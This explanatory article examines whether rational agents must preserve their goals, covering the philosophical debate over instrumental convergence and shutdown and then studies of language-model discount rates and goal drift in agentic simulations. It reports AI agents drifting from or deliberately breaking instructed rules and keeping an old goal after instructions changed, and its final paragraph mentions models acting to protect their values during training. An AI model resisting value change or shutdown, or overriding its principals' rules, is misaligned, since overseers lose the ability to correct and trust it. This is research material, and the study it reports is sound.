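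The details depend on how one states the requirement. On a "narrow-scope" reading, anyone who has an end must intend the means she believes necessary for it. On a "wide-scope" reading, she must avoid the combination of having the end, believing some means necessary for it and not intending that means, so she can comply by intending the means or by giving up the end.

The wide-scope reading supports Southan and colleagues if Marian stops caring about the wall at the moment she decides not to press the button. But in the example she keeps her goal until that night. For the rest of the day, she wants a blue wall, believes she must press the button to get one and doesn't intend to press it. This is irrational on both readings. The timing argument is therefore more convincing for an agent that can drop a goal at will than for one that lets a goal lapse later.

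This criticism doesn't depend on any requirement that holds across time. A defender of time-slice rationality could accept it, because all three attitudes are present on the first afternoon.

The reason Southan and colleagues give for their exception also seems to apply too widely. Suppose a dying novelist wants her last book to appear after her death, but leaves no instructions for her publisher, though she knows they are needed. Since the dead have no goals, she never fails to achieve a goal while she has it, yet she has surely neglected a means to her end. Southan and colleagues could reply that their exception covers only the loss of the goal itself, and that instructions are an ordinary means. But they justify the exception by saying that the failure comes when the agent no longer has the goal, which is also true of the novelist.

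If the same reason excused an agent that allowed someone to switch it off, means-rationality wouldn't require self-preservation either.

### Does the argument assume an unusual agent?

Other critics suspect that the argument is really about agents that don't look ahead, or that judge the future by the values they will have then. The clips and cakes example and the 2016 proofs showed that neither kind has a reason to protect its goals.

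An agent that plans only two steps ahead can have a reason to keep its goal, because a new goal adopted at the first step might lead it to act against its current one at the second. But as in Holtman's simulations, the agent loses nothing by changing its goal if its actions stay the same. Suppose an agent wants to make clips without killing anyone, and plans to fetch wire today and make the clips tomorrow. If killing someone tomorrow couldn't get it any more clips, it can delete the condition against killing from its goal today.

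Southan replied that the argument assumes neither kind of agent, isn't about any particular utility function, and doesn't predict what an agent will do. He thought an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still take into account that it won't have that goal later. It could then regard failure as irrelevant in a future without the goal. He conceded that this might amount to not using the present goal.

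In one example from the discussion, Ronya's goal on Monday night is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She can keep the goal or abandon it, and a friend will offer her cake on Tuesday. A critic argued that on Monday she should keep the goal, because she would turn down cake once if she abandoned it and never if she kept it. Southan counted no failures in either case, because if she abandons the goal, turning down cake on Tuesday is no longer a failure by her own goals.

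### Writing the answer as a utility function

One can try to turn Southan's way of counting into a formula. Let g_t be 1 if the agent still has its original goal at time t, and 0 if it doesn't. The agent could then maximise

E[sum over t of g_t · V_t0(s_t)]

This formula uses the agent's present utility function throughout, as in current-utility evaluation, but counts only the times at which the agent still has the goal. The following calculation, which isn't from Southan and colleagues, applies it to Marian. Suppose she scores the wall once, at the end of the second day, and has a 90 per cent chance of finishing it if she keeps her goal.

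| How Marian scores the wall | Press the button | Don't press it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue 1, any other colour 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Blue 0, any other colour −1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The two rows express the same preferences about walls and differ only in their zero point. In the first, Marian presses the button because her goal gives her a chance of success. In the second, she doesn't press it, because the goal can bring only failure and she can't fail without it. Ronya's case is like the second row, except that she is certain to eat the cake if she keeps her goal, so both options score 0.

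The formula therefore doesn't make dropping a goal generally acceptable. Depending on the zero point, it can give the agent a reason to protect the goal or to get rid of it. An agent with a reason to get rid of its goals would be safest with none, which Southan and colleagues probably don't intend.

One could force a tie by giving histories in which Marian loses her goal the value she would have expected if she had kept it. This is the kind of compensation Armstrong proposed for shutdown. But the smallest advantage breaks a tie. Marian wouldn't press the button if it took a minute she would rather spend on something else, and she would press it if it came with a free coffee. Southan and colleagues claim that dropping a goal isn't irrational even when keeping it has a clear advantage.

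A gap in the agent's preferences comes closer to this. The agent might have no preference between keeping its goal and dropping it, just as Thornley's agents have no preference between running for one day and running for two. It would still have no preference if one of the options were slightly improved. But as with Thornley's agents, no single utility function can represent such preferences, and they differ from those of the expected utility maximisers in Omohundro's argument.

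Some goals do fit the formula with g_t. Parfit described desires that are conditional on their own persistence, such as wanting to swim when the moon rises, provided one still wants to by then. Ronya's goal may be of this kind. If she lost her taste for cake, few people would think she had let her earlier self down by refusing a slice. But if Marian wants the wall to be blue whatever she later thinks of the colour, the formula misrepresents what she wants.

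### What having a goal involves

Southan now thinks the paper's title, which suggests that the dispute is about timing, is misleading. He kept it after revising the argument because he worried that the journal might treat a retitled paper as a different one. One critic concluded from the revised argument that it is really about what goals are like when separated from desires.

The critic doubted that there can be such goals. If you tell your boss that your goal is to finish a report, but you have no desire to finish it, your boss might reasonably think you are lying. On this view, an agent has a goal only if something in it leads it to choose actions that it expects to achieve the goal. Deciding to abandon the goal would make success less likely, so whatever leads the agent to pursue the goal would also stop it from deciding to abandon it.

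*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* discusses the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's work on whether an agent's goals are final. It presents a stronger version of Omohundro's argument, in which an agent fixated on maximising a utility function never chooses an action that it foresees will alter that function. "Never" is too strong, because an agent that wants clips will give up that goal in exchange for enough clips. The argument also treats a goal as a utility function that the agent maximises. Southan defines a goal more loosely, as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and this definition doesn't specify how the agent should compare different times.

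Another critic therefore separated what an agent wants from how it evaluates the future. Two agents can both want clips, while one uses current-utility evaluation and the other uses future-utility evaluation. If current-utility evaluation is part of having a goal, then anything with a goal has some reason to protect it, but the instrumental convergence thesis applies only to agents that evaluate the future this way. If it isn't part of having a goal, the thesis needs a further argument that rational agents must use current-utility evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the proposal that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to have a desire or intention. That would support the critics to some extent, but an agent can tend to pursue its ends and still abandon one of them.

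People don't seem to treat all their desires alike. In a comment under *To what degree do we have goals*, someone says that if he wanted peace on earth, he wouldn't press a button to remove that desire, but if he "wanted" heroin, he would press it and consider the problem solved. One could say that he doesn't really have heroin as a goal, which is why he puts "wanted" in quotation marks, or that he has several goals and losing this one serves the others. Thorstad makes a similar point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. An agent with several goals may therefore have reason to drop one of them, even judging by its present values.

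Gandhi is a common example in support of goal preservation, because he would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Southan thinks moral belief could explain this refusal. If Gandhi believes killing is wrong, he has a reason not to turn himself into a killer, but defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis can't assume that there are moral facts. Well-being could also explain it. Someone who gives up a goal may make her own life worse, which would be imprudent, but an artificial agent may have no well-being to lose.

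Critics reply that a pure egoist, who wants only his own pleasure, would refuse a pill that made him generous, and that he needs no moral beliefs to do so. Southan agrees that the egoist might want to stay as he is, but sees no reason why he should. Southan imagines Ally, who treats everyone's interests as her own, and Egon, who cares only about his own interests, and says he would need an explanation of why each of them ought to protect their goal. The critics can explain why both would refuse a pill that changed their goals, since both judge it by what they care about now. But this doesn't show that either would be irrational to judge it differently.

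One critic was content to drop the claim about rationality. He thought developers would probably build agents that judge the future by their present values, because people roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful agents that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes more than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to. They meant their thesis to cover any likely superintelligence, including one quite unlike people or present AI systems, whereas the critic's version depends on what training produces.

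## From 2024: measured time preferences and goal drift in language models

If goal preservation depends on what training produces, researchers can study it in models that have already been trained. They have begun to do this with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some studies measure how a model weighs sooner against later rewards, and others test whether a model working as an agent sticks to a goal someone has given it. The evidence is still thin. The studies of rewards rely mostly on hypothetical choices about money, and the studies of goals rely on a few simulated jobs, with five to twenty runs of each test.

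### From choices to a discount curve

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which a model would choose each option equally often. If that sum were $1,250 at twelve months, a dollar in twelve months would be worth 1,000/1,250, or $0.80, now. The values for all the delays gave them a discount function, to which they fitted a geometric and a hyperbolic curve.

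For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely and the geometric one fitted badly. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the geometric fit worsened. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish this, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep or shallow over five years even though it eventually falls more slowly than any geometric one. The result also covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, since the researchers left out the rest.

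A hyperbolic curve suggests that a model would change its plans as a reward came closer. Halevy showed that answers from a single day can't establish this for people, because they may answer the same question differently a month later. But a language model that isn't retrained will give each answer with the same probability if it receives exactly the same prompt next month. It therefore satisfies time invariance automatically, so a single session could reveal an inconsistency.

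*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a suitable test for preference reversal, in which the model chooses between a small reward now and a larger one slightly later, and then between the same rewards with both in the distant future. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the $1,000 immediately, so their curve predicts a reversal but doesn't demonstrate one. An agent that works for a month may also see its earlier plan, which changes the prompt.

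*EconEvals* (2025) uses a single annual rate instead of a curve. The researchers asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options half the time. They then found the constant rate that best matched the answers, along with a reliability score, which is 1 for a perfect match. Some of the results were:

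| Model | Annual rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 |

The Sonnet and GPT-5 mini figures are the highest and lowest of all 16. Newer models tended to be more reliable. The method allows only constant rates, so it can't show whether a hyperbolic curve would fit better. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was noticeably more impatient over one month than over longer delays. A hyperbolic curve would predict this, but the same pattern would appear if the model assumed a fixed cost for switching to the later payment.

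### How far the answers shift

*LLM economicus?* (2024) reported that every model it tested discounted money more steeply than people do. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that models discounted less steeply than people. They used a questionnaire designed for people and fitted the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + κ · delay), with the delay in days. κ was below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people. A reward 100 days away would therefore keep more than 66 per cent of its value for the models and about 43 per cent for a person.

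These figures don't fit well with those from *EconEvals* either. With κ at 0.002, a reward a year away counts for 58 per cent of its value, whereas at an annual rate of 5 per cent it counts for about 95 per cent. The studies used different models and asked different questions, so there is no single figure for the patience of language models.

Small changes in procedure can matter too. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models write out their reasoning before answering, a small model became more biased towards the present and a somewhat larger one became more patient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated higher discount rates for an early GPT model in languages whose grammar marks the future strongly than in those that mark it weakly. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested newer models on a related question, how much money would make an inconvenience acceptable. Switching the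 prompt from English to another language changed the answers far more than any other alteration, even for a Llama model that hardly reacted to the others.

By contrast, adding a name for the user made almost no difference in *EconEvals*. Across 36 names and six models, the choice of model explained 98 per cent of the variation in rates. When the researchers made a stronger change, adding a sentence that stated the user's own interest rate, models chose correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time for stated rates from 1 to 20 per cent. The models can evidently do the arithmetic, and a single sentence is enough to replace the rate they would otherwise apply.

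Other work suggests that models may not always have a discount rate to measure. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. A bigger bonus should make waiting more attractive and a longer delay should make it less attractive, but most models didn't show this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on financial risk. The models ranked investments consistently, and almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. However, moving an option in the list or adding a clearly worse third option could change the strength of a model's preferences. This rarely changed the model's choice unless two options were nearly equal. If the same is true of choices about time, it is a problem for estimates of discounting,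 which rely on finding the point at which a model is indifferent.

### What a choice about money reveals

Even consistent answers wouldn't show how much a model cares about the future, because choices about money also reflect interest rates, as Ramsey noted. A model that chooses for a user may be applying an ordinary interest rate. Most of the rates in *EconEvals* are what one would expect from a cautious financial adviser.

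A model may also be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a chatbot's explanation of its answers to a series of such choices. The chatbot wrote that it had no personal preferences or use for money, and that it had recognised a standard experiment and estimated where a typical person would switch, citing Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting. Such explanations may not describe what produced the answers, but this one shows how a model could produce a hyperbolic curve without being impatient, because its training data includes textbooks that describe the curve.

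Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models choose sensibly when given a deadline. The options were $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and the prompt set a deadline of between one and five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nevertheless chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on which option came first. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose the smaller sum at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. The Qwen model had given steady answers about time when there was no deadline, so steady answers on a questionnaire are a poor guide to whether a model can act on a goal with a deadline.

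Some evidence suggests that models' stated preferences carry over to other answers. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to models' choices between pairs of outcomes, then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The fitted function therefore predicts some answers beyond the choices it was fitted to, but it still describes only what a model writes when asked. It doesn't separate what the model might want for its own sake from what it has learned to say.

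### Agents under pressure

Tests of goal drift measure actions instead. An agent receives a goal and then works for many steps under pressure to pursue a different one. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a set of instructions at the start of the model's input, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news articles and emails in favour of the other goal, but none ordered it to switch.

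The researchers scored drift by comparing each run under pressure with a run without it. If, without pressure, an agent put 80 per cent of its money into shares that suited its goal, and under pressure it put in 60 per cent, its drift score was 0.2. They tested four models from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. When the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal, most of the drift disappeared.

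In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits for a while as a means to reducing emissions, then go back to reducing them directly. This tests whether an instrumental goal can take the place of the goal it was meant to serve. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell the old ones.

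Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated word fragment, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their recent behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call it only suggestive. If it is right, the agents acted more from habit than from a new desire for profit.

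### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the same kind of pressure, all of these kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with hardly any drift. The new prompt was more explicit, but GPT-4o mini still drifted with it, so the prompt doesn't account for all the improvement.

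The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. In one test, GPT-4o mini ran for 30 steps and a newer model then continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. Only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder test, where the earlier agent had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal. Many of the other models in that test invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, which looks more like an incomplete correction than a change of goal.

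Results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, models were instructed to treat insured patients first but were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models kept to the instructions for 45 steps, and they recovered from inherited drift more easily than in the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a fund. They ran each of these tests only five times.

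An agent can also fail to finish a task when no other goal competes with it. *Push Your Agent* (2026) measures whether agents keep working until they have completed a set number of items, with an outside check on the count. Even leading commercial agents had difficulty when the number was high. An agent that stops early may have lost interest or lost count, and its behaviour would look the same in either case.

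### When an instruction meets other values

Copying and confusion don't explain every case. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three programming agents a rule and then twelve tasks, and ran each experiment ten times. Some rules favoured convenience, efficiency or usefulness over security or privacy, and others did the reverse. The code contained objections to the rule, written as comments. For example, one rule required the agent to write passwords into the program, and a comment from a security reviewer warned against doing so.

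GPT-5 mini was told to favour efficiency over security. It followed this rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke it in every run. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much less likely to break rules that protected security or privacy, but comments could lead Grok Code Fast 1 to stop protecting privacy.

Saebo and colleagues also had another model read the agents' messages for signs that they had broken a rule deliberately. For GPT-5 mini in the efficiency case, this gave nearly the same result, with planned violations rising from zero to 100 per cent. But in some runs without hostile comments, agents broke the convenience rule more and more often without announcing a plan to do so. The researchers think these agents may have failed to follow the rule rather than chosen to break it. A count of violations can therefore include both accidental and deliberate ones.

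Even a deliberate violation needn't mean that the agent's terminal values have changed. If training gave GPT-5 mini a strong preference for secure code, it could have had that preference from the first task and acted on it once the comments convinced it that the danger was real, like the doctor who withholds penicillin after learning of an allergy. Or the agent may want to do what its users want, and treat a colleague's warning as better evidence of their wishes than the original rule. In both cases the instruction was one influence on the agent's choice rather than its utility function.

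*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that testers have no accepted way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives. Several research groups have proposed measures, but none has become standard.

### Keeping an old goal

In one test, Menon and colleagues counted it as a failure if an agent kept its original goal after its instructions changed. The agent pursued profits for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched.

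The agents that carried on may not have noticed the new prompt, or may have given more weight to their own earlier actions, so their behaviour does not show that they were trying to preserve their goal. They did nothing to prevent the change, which had already happened. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' proofs would foresee a change of goal and act beforehand to avoid it.

These drift experiments also do not alter the model itself. Its parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout, and only the text it receives grows. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the model follows a single policy, and some utility function over histories fits that policy, including the drift. The experiments help show whether someone can rely on an agent to finish a job as instructed, but they provide little evidence about what it would do if someone offered to change its values.

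Mazeika and colleagues came closer to that question by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asking models to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. One would expect this from current-utility evaluation, but models could give the same answers because people often write about their own values this way. The researchers add that the result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. In training experiments, however, some models have acted to protect their existing values without being prompted to do so.
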